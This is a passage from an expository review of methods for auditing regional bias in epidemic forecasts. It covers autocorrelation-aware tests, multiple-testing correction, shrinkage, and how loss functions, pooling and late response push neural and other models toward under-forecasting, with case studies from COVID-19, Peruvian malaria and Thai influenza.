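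An evaluator has to regress outcomes on forecasts. If the evaluator instead sorts the weeks by outcome, even an ideal forecast will look too low in the worst weeks, because the unforeseeable part of the outcome was large in those weeks. A chart of "error at the peak" has this problem, since nobody knew at the time which week would be the peak.

### Comparing two models

The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether one model is more accurate than another. For each week, the evaluator converts both models' errors into losses, such as squared errors, and subtracts one from the other to get dₜ. If d̄ is the average difference over T weeks and v is its long-run variance, calculated as above, the statistic is

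DM = √T × d̄/√v

A large positive or negative test statistic is evidence against equal accuracy. The test cannot distinguish over-forecasting from under-forecasting when it uses squared or absolute errors, because these have no sign. An asymmetric loss that penalizes under-forecasts more heavily restores some of this information.

Comparing two models' signed errors is often more useful for studying regional bias. Their errors for the same state and week differ by exactly the difference between their forecasts, because the observed count cancels out, along with its unpredictable variation. The difference can therefore be much less noisy than either error, and a year of data may be enough to establish that one network forecasts lower than a baseline in Ohio. Determining which of them is biased still requires the observations, which are autocorrelated.

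### The block bootstrap

The block bootstrap replaces the variance formula with resampling. The evaluator cuts the record into blocks of consecutive weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the original, and calculates its mean error. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means forms a 95% interval. Consecutive weeks stay together inside a block, which preserves most of the autocorrelation. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for spatial epidemic forecasting, resamples months in this way to get intervals for its error measures.

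When the data cover many regions, each block should include every region for the same weeks, so that a wave shared by ten states remains one event in the resampled data. If errors one week apart have a correlation of 0.8, errors ten weeks apart still have a correlation of about 0.1, so blocks should last at least ten weeks. A year contains only five such blocks, too few for a trustworthy interval.

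### What the tests found in COVID-19 forecasts

Coroneo and colleagues applied small-sample tests to eight teams' forecasts of cumulative US deaths, including those from Georgia Tech's DeepCOVID network. They used teams that had submitted every week from June 2020 to March 2021. The record had only 40 weeks, and they split it into two waves of 20 weeks each because errors became much more variable in November. At that length, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57, or to 2.78 with a second method of estimating the variance. A block bootstrap gave largely the same results.

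All eight teams forecast too few deaths on average, at every horizon from one to four weeks. Coroneo and colleagues tested the forecasts' accuracy, not whether their average errors differed from zero. The effective-sample formula allows a rough test of the latter, using the one-week-ahead figures for DeepCOVID and a compartmental model from the University of Massachusetts (UMass).

| | DeepCOVID | UMass |
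| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean signed error, deaths | −2,695 | −3,364 |
| Standard deviation | 3,652 | 3,694 |
| Correlation between successive weeks | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| t if errors were independent | −4.7 | −5.8 |
| Effective sample size | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| t after correction | −2.9 | −1.8 |

UMass had the larger average error, but the evidence of bias is stronger for DeepCOVID. Even −2.9 probably overstates that evidence, since DeepCOVID's errors still had correlations of about 0.4 at lags of two to four weeks, where the formula assumes 0.18 or less. Part of the correlation also comes from combining two different periods, because DeepCOVID's mean error shifted from −962 in the first wave to −4,429 in the second, and such a shift appears as autocorrelation in the combined record.

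The four-week-ahead forecasts from Johns Hopkins University had a mean error of +6,590 deaths in the first wave and −12,129 in the second. The waves need separate estimates because the average over both, −2,770, does not reflect the error in either one.

In the Diebold-Mariano tests, no team beat a simple benchmark, a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals, at one week ahead. At three and four weeks ahead, DeepCOVID significantly beat the benchmark in the first wave, with test statistics of 2.96 and 3.48 under squared error, but no team did in the second wave. When the tests used a loss that penalized under-forecasts more heavily, the teams' significant advantages disappeared, mainly because most teams had forecast too few deaths.

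Coroneo and colleagues suggest that a more transmissible variant may have contributed to the larger errors of the second wave. They also suggest that teams may have been minimizing a loss function other than squared error, which can produce biased and correlated errors. That would explain forecasts that are too low only if the loss functions favored low forecasts, and most health agencies would not deliberately choose one that did.

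An earlier version of the paper, Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2020), had only 15 weeks of data but also tested forecasts for four states. The teams generally did worse against the benchmark in those states than nationally. One team beat it in Florida, but none did in New York, Texas or California. These results also measure accuracy, not whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

### False alarms across fifty states

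Testing 50 states separately at the 5% level will flag an average of 2.5 even if none has a real bias. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Epidemic waves shared across states leave the average at 2.5 but cluster the false alarms, so one season may produce none and another ten, all in the same part of the country. On a map, ten adjacent states with the same apparent bias can easily be mistaken for a real regional pattern.

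Climate scientists have the same difficulty with maps of temperature and rainfall, and most seem to ignore it. In *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant*, Schutte, Olivetti and colleagues randomly sampled 50 articles cited in a chapter of an international climate report. Of the 18 that assessed significance on a map, 17 did not correct for the number of tests.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at the 0.05 level each of 50 states would need a p-value below 0.001. This guards against even one false alarm but misses many real biases. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the states flagged. The evaluator chooses a limit q, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times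 q/N. The evaluator then flags that state and every state before it.

With 50 states and q = 10%, the limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. Suppose the eight smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005, 0.009, 0.0095, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1. The fifth is the last one below its limit, which is 0.010, so the procedure flags the five states with the smallest p-values. This includes the fourth, even though it exceeds its limit of 0.008. Separate tests at 5% would have flagged eight states, and Bonferroni's correction would have flagged one.

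The correction's p-value limit depends on which regions are tested together. Schutte and colleagues show this with winter temperatures after disruptions of the polar vortex. Across most of the Northern Hemisphere, the limit was about 0.009. When they applied the correction to northern Europe alone, where the signal is strong, the limit was about ten times higher, which is looser than an uncorrected 5% test. An evaluator who notices low forecasts in the Southeast and then runs the correction on southeastern states only would loosen the limit in the same way. Schutte and colleagues recommend choosing the area in advance, and testing a regional average when the question is about the region as a whole.

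Resampling can help estimate how many states a test will wrongly flag as biased when epidemic waves hit several states together. *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) makes a similar estimate for rainfall trends by reshuffling the data to remove any real trend but keep the correlation between places. A forecast evaluator could subtract each state's mean error to remove any bias, resample blocks of weeks for all states together, and count how many states the tests still flag.

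### Estimating each region's bias with help from the others

A p-value does not give the size of a bias, and a list of the states with the largest average errors will mostly feature small states with noisy counts. Hierarchical models deal with this by treating the states' true biases as draws from a common distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation τ that the model estimates from all the states. If a state's measured bias has a standard error s, the improved estimate is

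μ + w × (measured bias − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The noisier a region's measured bias, the further its estimate moves toward the average. In a hypothetical example on the log scale, the average bias μ is −0.05 and the standard deviation of true biases across regions, τ, is 0.10. A small state has a measured bias of −0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, so the weight on its own measurement, w, is 0.2 and its estimate shrinks to −0.12. A large state has a measured bias of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, so w is 0.8 and its estimate is −0.17. After shrinkage, the large state has the worse estimated bias, with forecasts about 16% too low, compared with 11% for the small state.

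Shrinkage works only if the standard errors already allow for autocorrelation. Otherwise every w is too large and the noise stays in the estimates. Shrinkage also pulls a small state's estimate toward the average, which can hide a real problem if that state differs from the rest, for example because it has an unusual reporting system.

Another question is whether biases cluster geographically. A standard measure is Moran's I, which is positive when neighboring regions have similar mean errors and close to zero when the errors are scattered at random. With b as each region's mean error, b̄ as the average over N regions, and wᵢⱼ as 1 for neighbors and 0 otherwise,

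I = (N/Σwᵢⱼ) × Σ wᵢⱼ(bᵢ − b̄)(bⱼ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

To test it, the evaluator shuffles the mean errors among the regions many times and checks how often the shuffled maps give an I as large as the real one. A single wave that struck four adjoining states can produce the same pattern as persistent bias, so a significant result does not prove that the bias is persistent. The evidence is stronger if forecasts for the same regions are low again the next season, when the wave takes a different path.

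### Malaria in Loreto and the effect of boundaries

All of these methods use a fixed map of regions. In *Comparing watershed-based spatial units and administrative boundaries for malaria prediction*, Barja, Ascencio and colleagues (2026) examined how changing the map affects predictions. They used 297,324 malaria cases recorded from 2009 to 2018 in 1,829 villages in Loreto, in the Peruvian Amazon. They grouped the villages into 53 districts and, separately, into three sets of river basins, including a coarse set of 13 and a fine set of 76. For each grouping, they predicted monthly cases of *Plasmodium vivax* and *P. falciparum* malaria, mainly from climate and vegetation data.

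The study used one statistical model, a zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which suits counts with many zeros. It also used three machine learning models: random forest, support vector machine and XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees. None of these was a deep network, so the study is evidence about how to measure regional bias, and only indirectly about neural networks.

For every district or basin, Barja and colleagues calculated the mean monthly error per 100 inhabitants and assigned it to one of five classes:

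| Class | Mean error per 100 inhabitants |
| --- | --- |
| Strong overestimation | above +0.05 |
| Moderate overestimation | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Well calibrated | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| Moderate underestimation | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Strong underestimation | below −0.05 |

With two species and four groupings, each model had eight combinations. Overestimated units outnumbered underestimated ones in all eight for the negative binomial regression, in seven for random forest and in five for XGBoost, which had no combination with more underestimated units. For the support vector machine, underestimated units were more numerous in six combinations and overestimated units in none. All four models predicted the same cases, so the direction of the bias depended heavily on the algorithm.

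The choice of boundaries also mattered, though usually less than the choice of algorithm. For *P. falciparum*, switching algorithms within one grouping changed the share of well-calibrated units by 39 to 64 percentage points, while switching groupings with the same algorithm changed it by 15 to 21. The negative binomial regression strongly overestimated *P. falciparum* in 45 of the 76 fine basins but in only 7 of the 53 districts, even though its root mean squared error was lowest for the fine basins.

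The two measures can differ like this because small units tend to have small errors in cases but large errors per head. In a unit of 1,000 people, an average excess of just over half a case a month counts as strong overestimation. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within larger units. The basins and districts differ in number and shape, so the study can't separate the effect of using smaller units from the effect of following rivers.

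The five classes are based only on the size of the average error, with no test of whether it could be due to chance. One bad outbreak could put a basin in an extreme class. The study's 95% interval for the share of fine basins with strong overestimation is 48% to 70%, but it treats basins as independent, and basins along the same river probably share outbreaks. The contrast with the districts is large enough that it would probably remain even with a wider interval, but the class assigned to any particular basin is much less certain.

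### An audit procedure

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is biased in particular regions can put these pieces together in the following order.

1. **Collect archived real-time forecasts.** A hub's archive is the best source. If the evaluator has to rerun a model on past dates, the model must use only data available on each date. Brigatto and colleagues warn about later data leaking into the estimation, and for a pretrained model the leak may be in the training collection itself.
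2. **Fix the truth data.** Choose one rule for all regions, such as the count published eight weeks after each target week, and keep that version. Otherwise a later correction by one state's health department can look like a change in the model.
3. **Choose the regions, horizons, scale and epidemic phases before looking at the errors.** Define the phases by what was known at the forecast origin, for example whether reported admissions had risen for two weeks. Defining them by what happened next would make even ideal forecasts look too low during surges. Two or three phases are plenty, since each division leaves fewer weeks per group.
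4. **Estimate the bias with an interval.** For each region, horizon and phase, report the mean signed error in counts and on the log scale, with an interval that allows for autocorrelation, and the number of separate waves in the data. If the interval is wide, report that the record can't settle the question, which is different from finding no bias.
5. **Correct for the number of tests.** Apply the false discovery rate procedure to the whole list chosen in step 3, including the groups that looked uninteresting. Use shrunken estimates to rank regions.
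6. **Confirm on a later season.** Test only the flagged regions, and only in the direction already found. Their biases will usually look smaller the second time, because the first round selected regions partly for their bad luck, so the later season gives the fairer estimate of size.

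## How training objectives and pooled data push forecasts toward the average

A network can forecast too low in the same regions every season even when its code and data have no faults. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize a penalty called the loss, and the choice of loss determines whether the network forecasts the mean of the likely outcomes, their median or some other value. Epidemic counts are often skewed, so these values can differ widely. Separately, when one set of parameters has to fit pooled data from many regions, forecasts for unusual regions tend to move toward what is typical of the rest.

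### What each loss estimates

In an earlier hypothetical example, weekly admissions were equally likely to be 80, 90, 110 or 200. If a network's inputs contain no information about which value will occur, the network has to produce the same forecast x every time, and the best x depends on the loss function.

With squared error, the average loss changes with x at the rate 2(x − mean), so it is lowest when x equals the mean. With absolute error, raising x by one adds one unit of loss for every outcome below x and removes one for every outcome above it, and the two balance at the median. The pinball loss for quantile level τ charges τ for each unit of under-forecast and 1 − τ for each unit of over-forecast. The balance is then

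(1 − τ) × P(outcome below x) = τ × P(outcome above x)

which holds when the probability of an outcome below x is τ. At τ = 0.95, an under-forecast costs 19 times as much as an over-forecast of the same size.

| Loss | Best forecast | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | Mean | 120 |
| Absolute error | Median | Any value from 90 to 110 |
| Pinball loss at 0.95 | 0.95 quantile | 200 |
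| Absolute percentage error | A value at or below the median | 90 |

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general versions of these results and a simulation showing how misleading scores can be when the error measure doesn't match the quantity being forecast. The outcomes were volatile asset prices that averaged 1. One forecaster knew the true process and always gave the correct mean for the day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97, and a much lower percentage error. Forecasting the mean does not generally minimize either measure, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the scoring rule in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

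A forecasting network estimates the mean or median of what followed similar inputs in the past. If admissions have doubled in two weeks, a network trained to minimize squared error estimates the mean outcome after such a doubling. Minimizing squared error therefore does not by itself pull every forecast toward the yearly average.

Training on absolute error could help explain the low COVID-19 death forecasts that Coroneo and colleagues studied. This loss penalizes over- and under-forecasts of the same size equally, but it still produces forecasts below the mean when deaths are moderate in most weeks and very high in a few.

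### Training on logged counts

Many forecasters train on the logarithm of the counts, which evens out the spread of large and small values, then convert the output back to counts. In *Statistical Transformations and Normalization Strategies in Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Rana found that standardizing weekly COVID-19 deaths (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) did not even out the spread, but taking square roots first helped.

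The conversion back can introduce a bias. Suppose the log of next month's count, given everything in the inputs, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The count itself is then log-normal. A network trained on logs with squared error outputs μ, the mean of the logs, and the forecaster converts this to a count of e^μ. Half of the outcomes lie above μ on the log scale, and taking exponentials preserves their order, so e^μ is the median count. But the mean count is

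e^(μ + σ²/2)

because the exponential stretches high outcomes more than it compresses low ones. The forecast therefore falls short of the mean by a share of 1 − e^(−σ²/2), which depends only on σ. Here are two constructed regions with the same median:

| | Calm region | Volatile region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median, which is also the forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 113 | 165 |
| Mean signed error | −13 | −65 |
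| Error as share of the mean | −12% | −39% |

In this calculation, σ measures the variation the model can't predict, not how much the counts vary over the year. It normally grows with the forecast horizon. If each week adds an independent, unpredictable change with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, σ is 0.25 one week ahead and 0.5 four weeks ahead, and the shortfall grows from 3% to 12%. A model could therefore look almost unbiased one week ahead and clearly low four weeks ahead, even if it estimated the trend perfectly.

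Whether the forecast of 100 is wrong depends on what it is used for. If a hospital wants the median, the number that admissions are as likely to exceed as not, 100 is correct in both regions, and the average bias score is zero. If a health ministry wants to order drugs for ten volatile regions, it needs the mean, because the expected total is the sum of the regional means. The ten forecasts sum to 1,000, but the expected total is about 1,650. If a hospital wants enough beds for 95% of such months, it needs the 0.95 quantile, which is 228 in the calm region and 518 in the volatile one. The mistake is to publish the median as the expected count, or to add medians as if they were means. An evaluator who ranks regions by mean signed error should check for this first, since the volatile region will look far worse even though the model forecast the median in both.

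Quantile forecasts avoid the problem because converting logs back to counts preserves order, so the 0.95 quantile of the logs becomes the 0.95 quantile of the counts. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Flusion*, using fourth roots instead of logs. Flusion was the most accurate FluSight entry of the 2023–24 season, and its main component was a set of decision trees trained on the pinball loss, not a neural network. Leaving out the fourth root raised that component's mean WIS only from 30.3 to 31.1.

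### Which regions dominate a pooled model

Training a pooled model usually means minimizing the total loss over all regions and weeks. If two regions have the same percentage errors and one has ten times the admissions, the larger one contributes ten times as much to a sum of absolute errors and a hundred times as much to a sum of squared errors. The shared parameters therefore fit the larger region better.

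In a constructed example, a model forecasts next week's admissions by multiplying this week's count by a growth factor g, its only parameter. Admissions rise from 1,000 to 1,100 in region P and from 100 to 150 in region Q. The model uses the same g for both regions and is fitted twice by minimizing squared error, first on the raw counts and then on the counts divided by each region's current level.

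| | Region P | Region Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded next week | 1,100 | 150 |
| Forecast from raw counts (g = 1.10) | 1,104 | 110 |
| Signed error | +4 (+0.4%) | −40 (−26%) |
| Forecast from scaled counts (g = 1.30) | 1,300 | 130 |
| Signed error | +200 (+18%) | −20 (−13%) |

With raw counts, P's data determine g almost entirely, and Q's forecast is much too low because Q's epidemic was growing faster than P's. Had it been growing more slowly, the forecast would have been too high. Scaling the counts weights both regions equally and halves the error in Q's forecast, but P's forecast is now 200 admissions too high. No weighting makes both forecasts right, because the epidemics grew at different rates and the model has no parameter for that difference.

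In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), Arık, Li and colleagues forecast COVID-19 in US states and counties with a Google model that learned the rates at which people move between stages such as infected, hospitalized and recovered. They gave every location the same weight, and wrote that in this case "the locations with the high case counts dominate the learning". They considered this often desirable because they wanted a nationwide measure that represented every individual, and noted that users with other priorities could change the weights.

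Arık and colleagues also listed their symmetric loss as a limitation, because under-forecasts and over-forecasts have different consequences for policy and public health. They tried penalizing the two differently but found no consistent improvement in overall accuracy. A model trained with an asymmetric loss estimates a different quantity, so it will usually score worse on a symmetric measure, even if its forecasts would be more useful to a hospital.

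Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021) later evaluated the system in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*. For new deaths summed over the whole country, the average error was 28.8% in Japan and 7.1% in the United States. One suggested reason for the larger error in Japan is that a few prefectures dominated the training, since 78% of prefectures had fewer than 30 deaths in a 28-day period. Japan also had fewer cases to learn from and no usable hospital data, so it is unknown how much the dominant prefectures contributed to the error. It is also unknown whether the forecasts for prefectures with few deaths were too high or too low.

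Modelers usually address this by scaling the data. In *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026) took logs of daily COVID-19 cases from 46 countries and then standardized each country's series so that high-incidence countries would not dominate. Ray and colleagues divided admissions by population, took the fourth root, divided by the location's own 95th percentile and subtracted its mean.

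Each method changes which regions have the most influence. Dividing by population shifts influence from populous regions to those with high rates. Standardizing every series gives the regions roughly equal influence, so random fluctuations in a small state count as much as a real wave in a large one. Standardizing also hides each region's size. Flusion's trees received population as a separate input, and it ranked second among 114 inputs in how often the trees used it.

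### How shrinkage lowers some regions and raises others

Equal influence still leaves the forecasts of a pooled model too close together if its inputs only partly distinguish the regions. In a constructed example, three provinces have expected incidences of 2, 4 and 12 cases per 10,000 people, an average of 6. The model captures 70% of each province's difference from that average:

forecast = 6 + 0.7 × (expected incidence − 6)

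| Province | Expected incidence | Forecast | Signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| Middle | 4 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| High | 12 | 10.2 | −1.8 |

The regional errors cancel in the average. The earlier method for estimating regional biases used the same arithmetic, and shrinkage was useful there because it removed noise, but here it removes a real difference between regions.

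Forecasters sometimes add shrinkage deliberately. Arık and colleagues gave each location its own offset but added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets, which kept them small. Without the penalty, the model relied more on the offsets than on information shared between locations and generalized less well.

Shrinkage can also come from noise in the inputs. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, analyzed this for measurements of stars, using linear regression. If the inputs contain measurement error, the fitted slope is too shallow, so predictions are too low for high values and too high for low ones. In the simplest case, with one input, the slope shrinks by the factor

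variance of the true input / (variance of the true input + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true input, the factor is 0.8. More training data does not help, because the inputs stay just as noisy. Last month's reported incidence is a noisy input, especially in a small province.

Astronomers disagree about whether this compression toward the average is a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) reports that a neural network predicted the largest values too low and the smallest too high, although its average error was close to zero. The paper attributes this to regression toward the mean. Part of every extreme value is unrelated to the inputs, so no forecast could have included it.

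Whether errors in regional forecasts show a real bias depends on how the evaluator groups them. When the evaluator groups them by outcome, any imperfect forecast looks too low for the highest outcomes, as the earlier discussion of errors at the peak explained. Grouping by province is different because the forecaster knows in advance which province a forecast is for. If forecasts for the high-incidence province have an average error of −1.8 over many seasons, that error is a real bias, because the forecaster could have corrected it by adding 1.8 to every forecast.

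Forecasters may accept a bias toward the average because it reduces random error. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) describes this trade-off in models that estimate a person's age from brain images. After correction, the estimates were no longer biased toward the mean, but their squared error was generally higher.

Pooling can improve accuracy substantially. When Ray and colleagues trained Flusion's main component separately for each location, its mean WIS worsened from 30.3 to 37.8. Komodromos and colleagues used a transformer to forecast cases in Cyprus, and adding the other countries' data reduced its mean absolute error by 24% to 31% in three test periods. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (Hong and Baker, 2025) describes a network trained on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) data from seven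 US states, then fine-tuned (trained further) on each remaining state's own data. The network was about as accurate overall as single-state models and predicted the season's timing better. With one year of local data, it was more accurate than single-state models trained on three.

Both Flusion and the RSV network took location as an input, which lets a pooled model learn local differences. None of these comparisons used signed errors, so forecasts for some regions may have become more accurate but remained consistently too high or too low.

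### Influenza in 76 Thai provinces

*Leveraging universal and transfer learning models for influenza prediction in Thailand* (Lueangwitchajaroen, Anupong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct example of regional under-forecasting by a pooled network. The team used monthly influenza reports from 2010 to 2019, in cases per 10,000 people. Weather and air pollution data existed for only 22 of Thailand's 76 provinces, so they trained a "universal" network on those 22 and transferred it to the other 54.

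The networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of 8 to 128 units, and forecast a single month. One version used only the previous three months' incidence. The other used inputs selected from 27 candidates, which also included weather and pollution but no province identifier. The networks were trained on 100 months from each of the 22 provinces, or 2,200 examples, and tested on the last 17 months.

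Lueangwitchajaroen and colleagues ranked 20 model versions by root mean squared error (RMSE) across 50 runs. A network with two layers of 16 units that used only past incidence had the best median rank on the test months, 4.5. Linear regression and XGBoost did worst, and weather data did not consistently help.

Lueangwitchajaroen and colleagues report systematic under-forecasting in Bangkok, Rayong, Chiang Mai and Lampang. These provinces had higher average incidence than the others, and the model's errors on the training data were highest there. High incidence alone tends to raise RMSE, so the larger errors don't establish under-forecasting. The evidence for it comes from plots, in which the fitted curves stayed below the peaks in high-incidence provinces. All four were among the 22 training provinces, so a lack of data from them can't be the cause.

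For the other 54 provinces, the study compared three strategies. T0 applied the universal network with no further training, T1 fine-tuned one network on all 54 provinces together, and T2 fine-tuned a separate network for each. (The paper also describes T0 in one passage as trained on the 54 provinces' own incidence, so the comparison between T0 and T1 is hard to interpret.) These are the correlations between forecast and actual incidence for networks with 64 hidden units:

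| Strategy | Training months | Test months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0, no fine-tuning | 0.577 | 0.366 |
| T1, pooled fine-tuning | 0.579 | 0.383 |
| T2, province-specific fine-tuning | 0.805 | 0.705 |

The ranking by RMSE was the same. Of the nine versions, T2 with 64 units had the lowest average rank in both periods, and T1 did better than T0. Correlation doesn't measure bias, since forecasts that were always half the actual incidence would still have a correlation of 1 with it. But the gap between T1 and T2 suggests that the provinces differed in ways that a shared network with three inputs could not represent.

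Pooling improved forecasts in Flusion but made them worse for the Thai provinces, probably because the data differed. Flusion's target data covered only one typical influenza season, while each Thai province had 100 months of data. Flusion also took the location, its population and the week of the season as inputs.

Even T2's forecasts were still often too low when observed incidence was high, most clearly in the test months. Averaging across provinces therefore probably does not fully explain the under-forecasting, although fine-tuning may have preserved some of the universal network's shrinkage.

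### What could explain the Thai under-forecasts

Lueangwitchajaroen and colleagues suggest that the under-forecasting "may be due to" training that minimizes average error over many province-months. Months with low or moderate incidence are much more common than extreme peaks, so the networks produce smooth forecasts that shrink extremes toward the overall mean. They advise using the forecasts to follow trends, not to estimate the height of a peak.

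This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the rarity of peaks is not enough by itself. If the inputs reliably signaled a coming peak, a flexible network with enough examples would forecast a high value however rare such months were. There must also be another factor, such as uninformative inputs, too few peaks to learn from, or provinces that the network can't distinguish. The loss function matters too, because absolute error would have produced forecasts below the mean wherever incidence was right-skewed. The paper specifies squared error for XGBoost but no loss for the networks.

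An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, with the same network, inputs and test months.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss estimates the median | Train once with squared error and once with absolute error | Mean signed errors in the four provinces are near zero with squared error and negative with absolute error |
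| Pooling shrinks differences between provinces | Add a province identifier, or train on each province alone | Forecasts rise in the four provinces and fall in low-incidence ones |
| The data contain too few peaks | Train on an increasing number of influenza seasons | The shortfall shrinks with each added season |
| Part of each peak is unpredictable | Regress actual incidence on the forecasts | The slope is close to 1 and mean errors are near zero, although the highest months still exceed their forecasts |
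| The network responds late to outbreaks | Separate months of rising and falling incidence | Forecasts are too low during the rise and too high during the decline |

The easiest first step would be to give Bangkok, Rayong, Chiang Mai and Lampang the province-specific fine-tuning that the other 54 provinces received. If their mean signed errors stayed negative, pooling would be a less likely cause of the under-forecasting. Giving peak months extra weight in the loss would be a poor test, because it would raise the forecasts whether or not pooling was responsible. Because 17 months contain only one or two influenza seasons, each comparison would have to cover several training and test periods to show a reliable difference between provinces.

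## Late response to outbreaks, in deep learning and other models

The low forecasts for the Thai peaks may also have come from a late response. A model that forecasts from recent counts can't respond to a change in growth until the change appears in them. Its forecasts therefore tend to be too low while an epidemic accelerates and too high once growth slows. This can happen in every region, but because waves reach regions at different times, the errors can look like regional bias.

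### Why forecasts lag behind a wave

The persistence baseline repeats the last count. A simple trend forecast applies the latest growth rate again, so if admissions rose by 50% last week, it predicts another 50% rise. The table shows the signed errors of both methods' one-week-ahead forecasts for a constructed wave that starts with 100 admissions in week 1 and 120 in week 2.

| Week | Recorded admissions | Error of persistence | Error of trend forecast |
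| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 180 | −60 | −36 |
| 4 | 300 | −120 | −30 |
| 5 | 450 | −150 | +50 |
| 6 | 540 | −90 | +135 |
| 7 | 540 | 0 | +108 |
| 8 | 450 | +90 | +90 |
| 9 | 300 | +150 | +75 |
| 10 | 200 | +100 | 0 |
| 11 | 160 | +40 | −27 |
| 12 | 144 | +16 | −16 |

The persistence forecast is too low throughout the rise in admissions and too high throughout the decline. During the rise, the trend forecast is too low only in weeks 3 and 4, when growth is speeding up. In week 5, growth slows from 67% to 50% and the trend forecast is too high, even though admissions are still rising. It is too low again at the end of the wave, when the decline levels off.

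These errors increase quickly with the horizon. Suppose the weekly growth rate, measured on the log scale, rises by a every week, and the forecaster assumes it will stay where it is. Actual growth then exceeds the forecast by a in the first week, 2a in the second, and so on. The log error h weeks ahead is

−a(1 + 2 + … + h) = −a × h(h + 1)/2

With a = 0.1, the forecast is 10% too low one week ahead and 63% too low four weeks ahead. If growth instead slows at the same pace, the four-week forecast is 2.7 times the actual count. The error of a trend forecast depends on how fast growth is changing, not on how fast the epidemic is growing.

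A neural network isn't limited to either rule. It can learn to forecast a wave's acceleration if its inputs contain an early sign of the wave, such as a rise in the share of positive tests, and it has trained on enough past waves. If it has few waves to learn from, or if pooling and shrinkage pull its forecasts toward the average, it may behave more like the persistence baseline.

### How a late response can look like regional bias

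For the persistence baseline, the one-week-ahead errors in a test period sum to the last count before the period minus the last count in it, because the counts in between cancel. In the constructed wave, the errors for weeks 3 to 7 sum to 120 − 540 = −420, a mean of −84. The errors for weeks 8 to 12 sum to 540 − 144 = +396, a mean of +79.

Suppose an evaluator tests this baseline in two states over the same five weeks, and the second state had an identical wave five weeks earlier. The mean error is −84 in the first state and +79 in the second. A map would show opposite biases, although the method treats both states the same way. Over the next five weeks, the mean error in the first state would also be +79.

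Something similar happens if the test period contains a wave in only some of the states. Over all ten weeks, the trend forecast has a mean error of +35 in a state with a wave, because growth slows when counts are high. In a state where admissions stay flat, its error is zero. The states with a wave would therefore seem prone to over-forecasting, but this pattern would disappear in a season when the wave hit other states instead.

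An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing regions at the same phase of their epidemics, as in the audit procedure above. If forecasts made after two weeks of growth are lower for Ohio than for other states, relative to the outcomes that followed, a real regional bias is more likely. Most of the studies below combine regions, so they show how errors change over a wave but not which regions have the worst forecasts.

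### Eleven networks against the last observed value

*SpatialEpiBench*, published in May 2026, is the broadest test so far of how networks that use spatial information perform in outbreaks. It has 11 datasets, nine daily and two weekly. Ten are from the COVID-19 period in the United States, Canada and Australia, and include cases, deaths, hospital admissions, doctor visits and the share of tests that were positive. The other covers influenza-like illness in the United States up to the end of 2019.

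The benchmark team tested 11 spatiotemporal networks. Eight were general designs, many developed for road traffic, and three, including ColaGNN, were designed for epidemics. All 11 received only past values and a map of which regions share a border. The team compared them with three methods that forecast each region from its own history: the persistence baseline, a linear autoregressive model (ARIMA), and DLinear, which splits a series into trend and seasonal parts and forecasts each with a linear layer.

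Each forecast used the previous 12 observations and extended up to four weeks ahead. To imitate real-time use, the team retrained each model from scratch every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations, using 80 to fit the parameters and 20 to choose among versions. Each retrained model then made forecasts from the next eight dates.

One of the three main measures was the win rate, the share of forecasts closer to the outcome than a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Every method had a win rate below 50%, often far below, and almost all had a higher root mean squared error (RMSE) than persistence. For influenza-like illness, every method did worse than persistence one week ahead, but some did slightly better four weeks ahead.

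Almost no method beat persistence during outbreaks, when the networks should have had an advantage because persistence is always too low while counts are rising. The team marked the periods of significant growth separately in each region and recalculated the errors for those periods alone. All but two methods were significantly worse than persistence, with errors up to 12% higher, and the networks that used the map did especially badly.

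The team also calculated average signed errors, which showed that all the methods forecast far too low during outbreaks and slightly too high at other times. For example, in seven-day forecasts for a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year's Eve, several methods predicted only small increases, while others detected the outbreak only near its end.

These signed errors require some caution because the team identified outbreaks from the complete series, and selecting outbreaks in hindsight makes even an ideal forecast look too low during them. For example, if outbreaks take up a fifth of the days and a forecaster's errors average −40 during them and +10 otherwise, the overall mean error is zero, and the pattern could simply reflect that nobody knew when outbreaks would start. The comparison with persistence is stronger evidence of a late response, because the networks did no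 better than persistence, which does not predict growth.
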